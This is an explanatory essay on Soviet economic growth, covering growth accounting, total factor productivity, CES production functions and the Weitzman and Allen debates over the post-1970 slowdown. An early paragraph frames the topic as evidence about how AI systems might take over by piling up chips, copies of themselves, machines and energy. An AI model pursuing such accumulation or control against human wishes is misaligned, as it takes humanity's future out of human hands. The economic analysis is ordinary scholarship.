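# Extensive and intensive growth: the Soviet slowdown after 1970 and what it implies for an AI takeover

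## Growth from more inputs and growth from better use of them

Extensive growth is growth in output that comes from adding inputs such as workers, machines and farmland. Intensive growth comes from getting more out of the same inputs. Most economies grow in both ways at once, and economists try to separate the two because their prospects differ. A country can move a farm worker into a factory only once, but it can keep improving the factory as long as people have better ideas about how to run it.

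The Soviet Union is the best-known large case of extensive growth. From 1928, when the first Five Year Plan began, the government pushed capital and labour into industry, and output grew by more than 5 percent a year until about 1970, excluding the war decade. Growth then fell to about 2 percent a year in the early 1980s. Economists still disagree about why. Some blame weak innovation, while others think the country added machines faster than it could find people to work them, or that planners made a series of very bad investment decisions.

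The distinction also matters for how AI systems might take over, meaning gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. They might build up the means to do so by adding inputs (chips, copies of themselves, machines, energy), or they might need steady innovation. The Soviet record is evidence, though from a very different setting, about how far adding inputs can take an economy.

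### The growth accounting equation

Output here means gross national product (GNP), the value of the goods and services that a country's residents produce in a year, adjusted for inflation. Soviet statisticians published a narrower measure that left out most services, and they tended to enter new products at their high introductory prices, which exaggerated growth. Western economists therefore rebuilt the figures from physical quantities and individual prices. In *Soviet Economic Growth*, a 1987 survey of that work, the economist Gur Ofer puts growth for 1960–80 at 4.2 percent a year by the Western estimate, compared with 6.0 percent in the official figures.

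Three inputs go into the usual Soviet calculations: labour, land under cultivation, and capital, which is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. A production function is a formula that links the amounts of these inputs to the amount of output. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, looks like this with the numbers that fit Ofer's Soviet estimates:

output = A × labour^0.62 × capital^0.33 × land^0.05

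The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. One percent more labour raises output by about 0.62 percent, and one percent more capital raises it by about 0.33 percent. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output. The term A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined.

Written in growth rates, the multiplication becomes a sum and the exponents become weights. This is the growth accounting equation:

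output growth = 0.62 × labour growth + 0.33 × capital growth + 0.05 × land growth + TFP growth

Statisticians can estimate every term except the last, TFP growth, so economists find it by subtraction. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) reprints Ofer's growth rates, and those for 1960–70 make a good worked example.

| | Growth, percent a year | Weight | Contribution, percentage points |
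|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.7 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Capital | 8.0 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| Land | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All inputs | | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| TFP (the remainder) | | | 1.50 |
| Output (GNP) | 5.2 | | 5.20 |

Capital alone accounts for half of the decade's growth, inputs together for 71 percent, and TFP for the other 29 percent.

In a market economy, if firms pay each input roughly what its last unit adds to output, an input's weight equals its share of national income, and economists can read the weights off the national accounts. Soviet accounts recorded no market return to capital, because Marxist doctrine did not recognise interest on capital as a legitimate payment, so Western researchers had to assume one. They tried 6, 12 and 20 percent a year, and most settled on 12. The table uses the weights of Abram Bergson, the American economist who did much of the early reconstruction of Soviet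 accounts.

Estimates of TFP growth vary considerably with the weights given to capital and labour. The CIA put capital's weight at 0.412 and labour's at 0.558, which implies that inputs grew by about 4.25 percent a year in 1960–70 and TFP by only 0.95 percent. Bergson also tried a 6 percent return on capital in place of 12, which lowers capital's weight, and got 3.12 percent for inputs and 2.14 percent for TFP. So for the same decade and nearly the same data, TFP accounts for anything from a fifth to two fifths of growth, though inputs account for most of the growth in every estimate.

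### Diminishing returns and the elasticity of substitution

Suppose one driver with one truck hauls ten loads a day. A second truck helps him a little, because he can drive one while the other is being repaired or loaded. He can't drive both at once, so a third truck would add almost nothing. This is diminishing returns, where each added unit of one input raises output by less than the one before if the other inputs stay fixed.

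How fast the returns diminish depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, neither input can replace the other. If each truck needs exactly one driver, for example, a depot with one driver gains nothing from a second truck. If trucks could drive themselves, the elasticity would be well above 1, and the depot could keep adding trucks with hardly any drivers.

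The Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labor. For example, if a depot with ten drivers and ten trucks hauls 100 loads a day, and trucks have the Soviet capital weight of 0.33, then ten more trucks with the same drivers raise the total to about 126 loads, or 2.6 extra loads per new truck. Another twenty trucks raise it to about 158, or 1.6 per new truck. Each new truck adds less, but every doubling of the fleet still raises the total by 26 percent.

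The exact definition compares what one more driver would add to output with what one more truck would add. As the number of trucks per driver rises, an extra driver becomes more valuable relative to an extra truck, and the elasticity measures how quickly this happens. If it is 1, doubling the trucks per driver doubles the relative value of an extra driver. If it is 0.5, the same change quadruples it. When the elasticity is low, a shortage of drivers limits output early and severely.

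The weight of 0.33 used above stays constant only if the elasticity is 1. Below 1, capital's true weight shrinks as machines accumulate. An economist who keeps multiplying 8 percent capital growth by 0.33 then overstates capital's contribution and understates TFP growth. A falling growth rate can therefore mean either that the weights stayed constant and TFP growth collapsed, or that TFP growth held up and extra machines added less and less output. Allen points out that the usual Soviet TFP figures assume the Cobb-Douglas function, and that much of the dispute depends on the elasticity. Economists estimate the elasticity from data using a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

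### Three meanings of extensive growth

Writers on the Soviet economy use "extensive growth" in at least three ways, sometimes within a single paper.

In the plainest sense, extensive growth is growth that comes mostly from inputs. Soviet growth fits this definition, since Ofer attributes 76 percent of it over 1928–85 to inputs. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994) treats rapid Soviet growth as almost entirely input growth, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 percent a year that TFP contributed in the 1960s on Bergson's weights. The contrast with the United States is still large. Krugman cites an estimate by Robert Solow, who pioneered this kind of accounting, that technological progress explains 80 percent of the long-run rise in American income per head. Ofer's nearest Soviet equivalent is 37 percent for 1928–83, and the share fell from almost half to nothing over that period.

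*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) uses "extensive growth" in a narrower sense, to mean growth with a rising ratio of capital to output. In 1960–70 Soviet capital grew by 8.0 percent a year and output by 5.2 percent, so by the end of the decade the country had about 30 percent more capital for each rouble of output. Ofer uses the term the same way and explains why such growth can't last. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate of capital equals the share of output invested multiplied by output per unit of capital. When output per unit of capital falls, the investment share has to rise just to keep capital growing at the same pace. An economy that invested a fifth of its output in 1960 would have had to invest over a quarter by 1970. The share can't keep rising indefinitely, because people also need some of the output for consumption.

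Extensive growth can mean growth that comes from more inputs or growth that relies on a rising ratio of capital to output, and a country can fit one definition without fully fitting the other. If a country's workforce, land and machines all grow by 2 percent a year and output does the same, all of its growth comes from inputs, but its ratio of capital to output stays constant. Japan is the opposite case. Easterly and Fischer find that Soviet reliance on a rising capital-to-output ratio was no greater than Japan's or South Korea's, while Krugman credits Japan with fast growth in efficiency as well as in inputs. Japan's growth was therefore extensive by the capital-to-output definition but only partly extensive by the inputs definition.

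Textbooks often add a third meaning, growth in total output without growth in output per head, as when a country gains territory or people. Soviet growth did raise output per head. Over 1928–85 GNP grew by 4.2 percent a year and GNP per head by 3.0. Part of the gain per head came from inputs, because capital grew much faster than the population, and hours worked grew by 1.8 percent a year against 1.3 for the population. Ofer notes that labour rarely contributes to growth per head in this way. It can do so only for a time, since the share of a population that works can't rise above the share that is able to.

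Krugman claims that, in the long run, only rising output per unit of input can sustain growth in income per head, because adding inputs brings diminishing returns. How soon adding inputs stops raising income per head depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and on how many more workers can be brought into the workforce.

### What TFP measures and what it does not

In Krugman's example, a man with a bulldozer digs a ditch faster than a man with a shovel because he has more capital, not because he is more efficient. Growth accounting subtracts the bulldozer's contribution to output, and TFP is whatever difference remains.

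The remainder, TFP, includes more than technology. The economics blog Nintil points out in a long review of research on Soviet efficiency that TFP is a residual, so it picks up everything that affects how well an economy turns inputs into output. A machine that stands idle because it lacks a spare part still counts in the capital stock, and a worker whom the factory doesn't need still counts as labour, so both lower TFP. Ofer notes that the Soviet Union's hidden unemployment shows up as low productivity. Better schooling raises TFP, unless the economist has already included it in the figure for labour.

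An economy that wastes a tenth of its machines every year has lower TFP than it could have, but its TFP can grow as fast as any other economy's. Waste slows TFP growth only when it increases. Padma Desai, in a 1984 study that Nintil describes, estimated that the Soviet Union lost roughly 3 to 10 percent of its output in 1955–75 by putting capital and labour in the wrong uses, and that the loss was rising. Even if it had risen from 3 to 10 percent over those twenty years, it would have lowered TFP growth by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is noticeable but well short of the whole slowdown.

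Technology can therefore improve while TFP falls. In 1990 the economist Robert Whitesell interpreted the late Soviet figures this way, arguing that firms were still adopting some new technology but that waste was growing faster.

Errors in the data also end up in TFP. If the prices of new machines rose faster than their quality, and statisticians missed the difference, the capital stock grew more slowly than the published series suggests and TFP grew faster. If Soviet capital had grown 7 percent a year in the 1960s instead of 8, TFP growth would have been 1.8 percent rather than 1.5. Several British specialists argued in the early 1980s that Soviet investment figures contained this kind of hidden inflation. Ofer thinks it affected the capital series much less than the investment series, but he leaves the question open.

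### How the planned economy ran

The state owned most of the means of production, and the Communist Party's leaders set the economy's priorities. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these into Five Year Plans and then into annual plans, which governed daily work. Ministries for branches of industry such as steel or machine-building divided the targets among their firms. A manager's rewards depended mainly on meeting the year's output target, because one firm's output was usually another firm's input and a shortfall spread. Planners kept the targets taut, meaning barely achievable, and supplied the favoured sectors first when materials ran short. Central offices also set nearly all prices by adding a profit margin to average cost, and overhauled them only every ten or fifteen years. Prices were therefore a poor guide to scarcity, and profits to how well a firm was run. Firms that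 overspent could count on the state to cover them, an expectation that the Hungarian economist János Kornai named the soft budget constraint. These incentives led managers to hoard materials and workers, make their own spare parts, and employ an unofficial fixer, the *tolkach*, to chase late deliveries. Managers also avoided new products and methods, because any changeover interrupted production and put the year's target at risk.

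## How planning mobilized capital and labour, 1928–1970

The planning system wasted a lot of capital and labour, yet output grew quickly under it for four decades, mainly because in 1928 the country had millions of people in jobs where they produced very little. About 74 percent of the workforce was in agriculture. Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* compares Russian farms just before the First World War with farms in North Dakota, Saskatchewan and other parts of North America with a similar climate. Wheat yields and milk per cow were about the same, but the average North American farm was eight times as large and each worker produced far more. Machinery explains part of the difference, but Allen concludes that Russian villages had too many people even for their traditional methods.

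These villagers were surplus labour, and the towns had too few factories to employ them. With surplus labour, new machines don't run into diminishing returns, because a new driver is available for every new truck. Allen illustrates this with an economy where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0. As long as it has spare workers, 10 percent more capital gives 10 percent more output. Real production is less rigid, but the 1930s looked a lot like this. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 1940 agriculture's share of the workforce had fallen to 54 percent and output per head had risen by 80 percent. Electricity output grew ninefold and machine tool output twentyfold.

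### Machines that make machines

To build factories quickly, the government raised investment from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent by the mid-1930s. Soviet planners briefly tried exporting food to pay for imported machines, but the 1930s were a bad time to depend on exports, and they ended up making nearly all their equipment at home. How much the country could invest therefore depended on how much steel and machinery its own industry could produce.

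The Soviet economist Grigory Fel'dman had worked out what follows from this in the 1920s. He divided the economy into a producer goods sector, which makes machines and buildings, and a consumer goods sector. New machines can go to either one. If *e* is the fraction of producer goods that goes back into the producer goods sector, and output depends only on capital, then:

growth of the sector's capital = *e* × (its output ÷ its capital) − depreciation

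Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, puts the producer-goods sector's 1928 capital at 9.7 billion roubles and its output at 12.0 billion, or about 1.24 roubles of output per rouble of capital. Depreciation was 1.5 percent a year. If the sector reinvests 7 percent of its output in itself (*e* = 0.07), as in the 1920s, its capital grows by about 7 percent a year and doubles in a decade. With *e* at 0.23, Allen's figure for the mid-1930s, its capital grows by about 27 percent a year and ends the decade eleven times as large. The actual sector grew more slowly, because it also had to supply the army and the farms and needed workers as well as machines. Still, the formula shows why planners who wanted more of everything later would start by making steel for steel mills. Fel'dman expected consumers to gain too, once the larger sector began to equip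 textile mills and food plants.

### Soft budgets as a way of creating jobs

Factory managers also needed a reason to hire. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, peasants farmed their own land and sold food on the market, while state-owned industrial trusts had orders to maximize profit. A firm that maximizes profit stops hiring when the next worker would add less to output than his wage. If the wage is 3,000 roubles a year and the next worker would add 2,000, the firm turns him away. He stays in the village, where he adds almost nothing, so the country loses nearly 2,000 roubles of output a year.

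Soviet managers in the 1930s hired workers even at a loss, because they had output targets to meet and bank credit to meet them with, and the state covered the losses. This soft budget constraint, which Kornai criticised in the 1980s as a source of waste, subsidized employment in these years. How widely the subsidy applied is open to dispute. Vladimir Popov, an economist who studies planned economies, argues that planners usually subsidized some enterprises and industries at the expense of others, as governments with an industrial policy do elsewhere.

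### Allen's simulations of 1939

Allen estimated how much each policy contributed by simulating the economy year by year. In the model, births, deaths and migration from the villages determine the urban workforce, and past investment determines the capital stock. Production functions then calculate output from workers and capital. The producer goods left after the army, the farms and others take their share become investment, which comes into use over the next three years.

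He then changed one policy at a time. The table gives the simulated capital stock outside agriculture in 1939, in billions of 1937 roubles. The actual stock was 136.3 in 1928 and 344.7 in 1939.

| Share of producer goods reinvested in the sector (*e*) | Hard budgets | Soft budgets | Soft budgets and collectivized farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 162.9 | 192.7 | 201.0 |
| 0.12 | 186.3 | 225.1 | 237.3 |
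| 0.17 | 215.2 | 263.6 | 281.1 |
| 0.23 | 258.7 | 318.0 | 343.9 |

With the investment priorities of the 1920s and hard budgets, the simulated capital stock reaches only 162.9. Giving priority to heavy industry raises it by 59 percent, to 258.7. (Allen calls this a jump of 90 percent, measured against the 1928 stock.) Soft budgets add another 23 percent and collectivization 8 percent, bringing the stock to 343.9, almost exactly the actual figure. The same steps raise simulated output in 1939 from 240.6 billion roubles to 290.3, then 348.3, then 364.6, about 6 percent above the actual 344.9.

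The close match on capital is less impressive than it looks because it depends on setting *e* at 0.23. Allen's 1997 paper calculated from Soviet statistics that this share averaged 0.16 over 1929–34 and hardly varied from year to year. With *e* at 0.17, the full simulation falls 18 percent short of the actual capital stock. Allen also found that growth in inputs left about 2 percent a year of output growth unexplained. He assumed that new factories were responsible, so doubling the capital stock in the model raises efficiency by 19 percent. The simulated effect of a policy that builds more factories therefore includes this assumed efficiency gain.

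Nintil describes a review of Allen's book by the economic historian Paul Gregory, who objected that Allen had not tested how sensitive his results were to the underlying data. Gregory also thought it unrealistic to assume that planners divided workers between heavy and light industry as a market would. These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the ranking of the policies. Heavy-industry priority raises the capital stock by more than half in every column, while collectivization never raises it by more than 8 percent.

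### What collectivization cost and what it added

From about 1930 the state forced peasants into collective farms and took most of the food they supplied to the towns at low fixed prices. It deported those it classed as rich, the *kulaks*. Farm output collapsed, and Allen assumes that net output in 1933 would have been 51 percent higher without collectivization. Millions of people starved. Allen uses an estimate of 5.5 million excess deaths, most of them from the years of collectivization, though many scholars have proposed higher numbers. He calculates that the country had about as many calories per person in 1932 as in 1929, when there was no famine, and attributes the deaths to how the government distributed the food. The terror of 1937–38 caused about a million more excess deaths, according to the economist Michael Ellman, and sent over a million people to the camps.

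In Allen's simulations, collectivization raises capital by 8 percent and output by 5 percent by 1939. This happens because migration speeds up, as poverty and fear drove people out of the villages and into factories, where they produced at least something. The gain appears only when planners give heavy industry the highest priority. At the lower priorities simulated (*e* of 0.07, 0.12 or 0.17), collectivization reduces output in 1939. Allen concludes that the Five Year Plans would have worked almost as well with private peasant farming, and he calls collectivization a human catastrophe that brought meagre economic returns.

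Mark Harrison, another economic historian quoted by Nintil, doubts that Stalin could have had soft budgets in industry and a free market for food at the same time. Budgets were already softening in the late 1920s. Factories bid for materials, goods ran short in the shops, and peasants who had little to buy sold less food. Higher food prices made this worse, because peasants could then sell even less and still buy the few goods available. Harrison thinks the government had to either give up its control of industry or take control of the peasants too. If he is right, Allen's preferred policy was never an option, and the deaths came with this kind of mobilization.

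The critics also dispute Allen's finding that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Allen attributes the rise to people moving to the towns, where even badly paid workers consumed more than they had in the village. Using Soviet nutritional surveys, Stephen Wheatcroft found that people ate less in the late 1930s than before the revolution, and that their diet improved only in the late 1950s.

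### Whether Russia would have grown anyway

Some of the growth after 1928 might have happened under any government. In the early 1980s Gregory showed that farm output had grown rapidly in the last decades of the tsarist empire, where historians had seen stagnation. Allen accepts this but thinks the tsarist growth could not have lasted. Over half of it came from growing more grain and shipping it, at a time when world wheat prices were rising. Between the wars those prices collapsed, and most other wheat exporters stagnated or declined.

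The answer also depends on small differences in the estimated growth rate. Allen estimates that tsarist output per head grew by 1.7 percent a year, a rate that would have left Russia 22 percent poorer than the Soviet Union by 1989. Nintil gets 2.06 percent from newer data for the same years, 1885–1913, which is enough to close the gap when compounded from 1913 to 1989. Neither rate is strong evidence of what a different Russian government would have done after 1913. Gregory thinks a Russia with better institutions could have grown as fast as Germany.

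Part of the growth after 1928 was recovery from the First World War and the civil war. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimated in 2011 that output per head in 1928 was about a quarter below the tsarist trend, and that it did not clearly pass the prewar level until 1934.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues make the most detailed challenge to Allen in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013). They measured how far the economy departed from an ideal market, for example in the gap between what a worker adds to output in a factory and on a farm. By 1940 most of these gaps were smaller than under the tsars, so Soviet policy moved labour and capital to where they produced more. But TFP fell by 33 percent outside agriculture between 1928 and 1933, and by 19 percent on the farms between 1928 and 1932. They suggest that the causes were grain seizures, the removal of the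 best farmers, unskilled recruits in the factories and purges of engineers.

In a comparison with a projection of the tsarist economy, Soviet consumers in 1928–40 were worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption, although 14 points of this reflect the small capital stock the country already had in 1928, before the plans began. People born in 1940 gained about 16 percent over their lifetimes. A consumer who lived through both periods lost 1 percent, not counting the repression. The estimate of the later gains assumes that the Second World War never happened, and it depends heavily on how fast TFP would have grown after 1940.

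In the peer-reviewed version, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), the same economists attribute Soviet industrialization mainly to the removal of monopoly power and barriers to entry that had kept tsarist industry small. They find little support for "Big Push" theories, in which large-scale investment itself makes industry more productive. They agree with Allen that output targets and soft budgets helped move resources into industry, but productivity fell in their data, whereas in his model it rises with every new factory.

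### The productivity peak of the 1950s

Popov (2006) reports in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.6 percent a year in the 1930s and 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, when output per worker grew by 5.8 percent a year. On these figures, TFP accounts for about half of the 1950s growth in output per worker, so inputs alone don't explain the best decade of Soviet growth.

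Popov attributes the peak to the age of the machines. Planners preferred building new plants to replacing old equipment, because replacement stops production for a while and adds less output. This works well for about twenty years, roughly the service life of the equipment. After that, the old machines start to fail, and a growing share of investment only offsets the lost capacity. Recovery from the Second World War, which destroyed about a third of the country's wealth, probably also raised the 1950s figures.

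Other estimates don't show the peak, as this table of TFP growth in percent a year makes clear.

| | Ofer | Popov, elasticity of substitution 1 | Popov, elasticity of substitution 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.7 | 0.6 | |
| 1950s | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960s | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Much of the difference for the 1950s comes from labour. Ofer's figures imply that output per unit of labour grew by about 4.5 percent a year, while Popov's figure is 5.8 percent per worker. Whether the 1950s were exceptional depends on the elasticity. At 0.4, TFP growth has no peak and stays at 1.1 percent a year. TFP grows in all three columns in the 1950s and 1960s, so some of the growth came from better use of inputs.

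### Catching up with the United States

Soviet output was probably around a quarter of American output in 1928 and about half by the mid-1960s. These comparisons are rough because they depend on which country's prices the economist uses. Each country tends to produce a lot of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger in the other country's prices. The CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* gives Soviet output in 1955 as 53 percent of American output in dollars and 27 percent in roubles. Analysts usually published only the geometric mean of the two figures, which for 1955 was 38 percent.

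Around 1960 many Western observers expected the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* collects their statements. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told a congressional committee in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap would be dangerously narrow by 1970. In the first presidential debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of American output and warned of the day when it would reach 60 or 90 percent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to overtake the United States in output per head by about 1970.

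In the 1961 edition of his textbook, the economist Paul Samuelson expected Soviet output to overtake American output as early as 1984 or perhaps as late as 1997, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). Soviet output was then about half of American output, so the Soviet economy would have had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than the American one to catch up by 1984, or about 2 points faster to catch up by 1997.

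The Soviet Union's actual lead in growth was much smaller. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests, and the recovery that followed was limited. Meanwhile, American growth sped up. The CIA's ratio of Soviet to American output rose from 48 percent in 1961 to 51 percent in 1969, which means the Soviet economy grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the American one. At that pace, it would have needed about another ninety years to overtake the American economy.

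Specialists had noticed the slowdown by the mid-1960s, but textbooks took much longer to reflect it. The 1980 edition of Samuelson's textbook still forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, now between 2002 and 2012. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that American textbooks of 1960–80 described the Soviet economy as growing faster than the American one, yet gave the same ratio between their sizes throughout. They attribute this partly to the textbooks' assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently.

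## Weitzman in 1970: diminishing returns instead of failing technology

Soviet growth began to slow well before 1970. Output grew by 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s and 5.2 percent in the 1960s, and the annual figures showed a downward trend. Western specialists used growth accounting with the Cobb-Douglas function to find the cause, and found that TFP growth was shrinking. Ofer credits the economist Norman Kaplan with showing in 1969 that lower productivity growth, as well as slower input growth, had held the economy back. Most specialists blamed slow technological progress, which they traced to a planning system that gave managers little reason to try anything new.

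The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* (1970) that the apparent fall in TFP growth came from the choice of production function. He took figures for output, capital and labour in Soviet industry from 1950 to 1969 and estimated the elasticity of substitution instead of assuming that it was 1. He got about 0.4. With an elasticity that low, TFP in industry grew steadily at about 2 percent a year, and he found no statistically significant break between the earlier and later years. Growth slowed, on his account, because industry was adding machines much faster than workers, so each new machine added less output than the one before.

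### The CES function

Weitzman used the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = A[hK^−p + (1 − h)L^−p]^(−1/p)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is TFP. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 + p), and h sets the weight of capital relative to labour. Allen gives Weitzman's estimates as h = 0.639 and an elasticity of 0.403, so p = 1 ÷ 0.403 − 1 = 1.481.

With this function, capital's weight in the growth accounting equation is:

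capital's weight = h ÷ [h + (1 − h) × (K/L)^p]

Labour's weight is 1 minus capital's weight. If capital per worker, K/L, equals 1, capital's weight is h. When p is above 0, capital's weight falls as capital per worker rises. When the elasticity is 1, p is 0. Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so capital's weight stays at h however many machines the country adds, and the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

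### A worked example

Suppose an economy starts with K/L = 1, in whatever units make that true. Capital grows by 8 percent a year, labour grows by 1.5 percent, and technology never changes. With Weitzman's numbers, capital's weight at the start is 0.639, so output growth is:

0.639 × 8 + 0.361 × 1.5 = 5.7 percent a year

Capital per worker doubles in about 11 years. Since 2^1.481 is 2.79, capital's weight is then 0.639 ÷ (0.639 + 0.361 × 2.79) = 0.39, and output growth has fallen to 4.0 percent a year. After another 11 years, capital per worker is four times its starting level, the weight is 0.19, and output grows by 2.7 percent a year.

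| Capital per worker | Year | Capital's weight | Output growth, elasticity 0.403 | Output growth, elasticity 1 | TFP growth an economist would report using a fixed weight of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 5.7 | −0.9 |

Growth halves in 22 years without any change in technology, management or the growth of inputs. With an elasticity of 1, growth stays at 5.7 percent because capital's weight remains 0.639.

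The last column shows how a specialist of the 1960s would have read the same economy. With weights of 0.33 for capital and 0.67 for labour, inputs appear to contribute 3.6 percentage points of growth a year throughout. Growth falls from 5.7 percent at the start to 2.7 percent at the end, so the specialist would report that TFP growth had fallen from 2.0 percent a year to −0.9 percent. TFP growth is actually zero in every year, and the error comes from giving capital too little weight in the early years and too much in the later ones.

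A low elasticity also limits how far machines alone can raise output per worker. As K/L rises, the term hK^−p shrinks towards zero, and output per worker approaches A × 0.361^(−1/1.481), or 1.99 times its starting level. Quadrupling capital per worker brings it to 1.73 times. With an elasticity of 1 and the same starting weight, quadrupling would bring it to 2.4 times, and output per worker could keep rising without a ceiling. If the elasticity is below 1, the economy therefore ends up growing only as fast as its workforce unless its technology improves.

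Weitzman did allow technology to improve. Adding his 2 percent annual TFP growth to the example gives growth of 7.7 percent, then 6.0, then 4.7. The slowdown is still 3 points because steady TFP growth raises the growth rate by the same amount in each period.

### Machines without workers

If Weitzman was right, Soviet factories should have had more and more machines with nobody to run them, and they did. Allen cites figures showing that the share of jobs left unfilled on the first shift, normally the fullest of the day, rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital stood idle for lack of labour. According to Popov, the average number of shifts a day in industry fell from 1.54 in 1960 to 1.42 in 1970 and 1.35 in 1985.

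This is good evidence that labour had become scarce relative to machines. It is weaker evidence for an elasticity of 0.4 in particular, because idle machines would also pile up if planners kept ordering equipment that nobody needed, or building factories where few people lived.

### Allen's simulation

Weitzman's function describes the postwar years, when surplus labour was already running out. Thirty years later Allen tested whether it could also reproduce the fast growth of the 1930s. He put the function into a standard growth model and ran it from 1928 to 1989, repeating three steps for each year:

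1. Calculate output from the capital stock and labour with the CES function.
2. Multiply output by the share that the Soviet Union actually invested that year.
3. Take 3 percent off the capital stock for wear and tear and add the new investment.

The capital stock starts at twice a year's output. Labour equals the whole population, so that the model includes everyone who could work. Allen chose A to match output in 1928 and held it constant, so the simulated economy has no TFP growth. He skipped the Second World War by moving the 1940 capital stock straight to 1948, because output was about the same in both years.

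The simulated economy grows very fast under Stalin and slows down in the last decades of Soviet rule. In 1989 its output per head is within 10 percent of the actual figure. When Allen ran the model with an elasticity of 1, the slowdown disappeared.

In the simulation, a low elasticity and a high rate of investment are enough to produce both the rise and the slowdown, so we can explain the fall in growth without assuming that Soviet institutions got worse around 1970. This is an advantage over the technology explanation, because the institutions that discouraged innovation had been in place since the 1930s, when growth was fast.

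Allen's model could probably fit the same history with a fair amount of technical progress, so its close match without any does not show how much technology contributed. Weitzman found TFP growth of about 2 percent a year in industry. Adding that to the model over the 53 years it covers would multiply simulated output in 1989 by at least 2.9. Even 1.1 percent a year, Popov's rate for the whole economy at an elasticity of 0.4, would raise it by almost 80 percent. Starting the economy further along the curve in 1928, where extra capital adds less, could probably restore the match. The parameter h is capital's weight at the point where K/L equals 1, and the choice of units decides which year that is.

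The simulation also uses historical investment rates and doesn't explain why the elasticity should be so low. Allen doubts that it was, mainly because of Japan. In 1950 Japanese output per head was 1,873 dollars, compared with 2,834 in the Soviet Union, and Japan invested 17 percent of its output, compared with 22 percent. Both countries then raised these shares, to 38 percent in Japan and 35 percent in the Soviet Union by 1989. If the same production function had applied in both, Japan should have slowed down as sharply. But by 1989 it had almost twice as much capital per head as the Soviet Union, and output per head of 17,757 dollars compared with 7,078.

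Studies of Japan and other rich market economies usually put the elasticity at 1 or higher. A steel mill or a power station works in much the same way in Japan and the Soviet Union, so it is hard to see why machines would replace workers so much less easily in the Soviet Union. Allen concludes that the figure of 0.4 is an illusion produced by bad Soviet investment decisions.

### Why the data could not settle it

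Weitzman's estimate was shaky. Hocke, Kyn and Wagener (1976), in *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications*, repeated the exercise with almost identical figures for 1951–70. They found that capital and labour had both grown so smoothly that each had a correlation of about 0.98 or more with the calendar year. To separate the effect of more machines from the effect of better technology, an economist needs years in which one grew quickly and the other didn't, and Soviet industry had hardly any such years.

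Industrial output grew by 8.5 percent a year, capital by 9.6 and employment by 3.3. If capital's weight is 0.33, inputs account for 5.4 points of the growth and TFP for 3.1. If the weight is 0.64, inputs account for 7.4 points and TFP for only 1.2. Both weights fit the average growth rate exactly.

Hocke and colleagues used a CES function with steady TFP growth and found that their estimates depended heavily on how they measured labour. Counting employees gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.17 and TFP growth of 4.3 percent a year, while counting hours worked gave 0.56 and 1.3 percent. The elasticity of 0.56 had a standard error of 0.43, so they could rule out neither 0 nor 1. They were puzzled that their standard errors were so much larger than Weitzman's when the data were nearly the same.

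Weitzman had similar trouble with newer data. In *Technology Transfer to the USSR* (1979), he fitted several production functions to Soviet industry for 1960–75 while studying whether imported Western machines were more productive than Soviet ones. A CES function with steady TFP growth fit about as well as a Cobb-Douglas function in which TFP growth could change over time. The estimated elasticity of substitution for industry as a whole was 100, with a standard error of 5,770, which makes it uninformative. The estimates for chemicals (0.31) and petroleum (0.17) were much closer to his 1970 estimate. He wrote that some of the values were bizarre and that he did not really believe them.

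Other economists thought the statistics favoured him. Ofer lists Padma Desai in 1976 and Stanislaw Gomulka in 1977 among several who found that the CES function fit better than Cobb-Douglas. Gomulka did find significant differences between subperiods, which Weitzman had not, but productivity growth in his estimates showed no downward trend. Desai's results for the 1950s and 1960s were similar. (Popov places Gomulka in the other camp, among those who used the Cobb-Douglas function and blamed extensive growth itself.)

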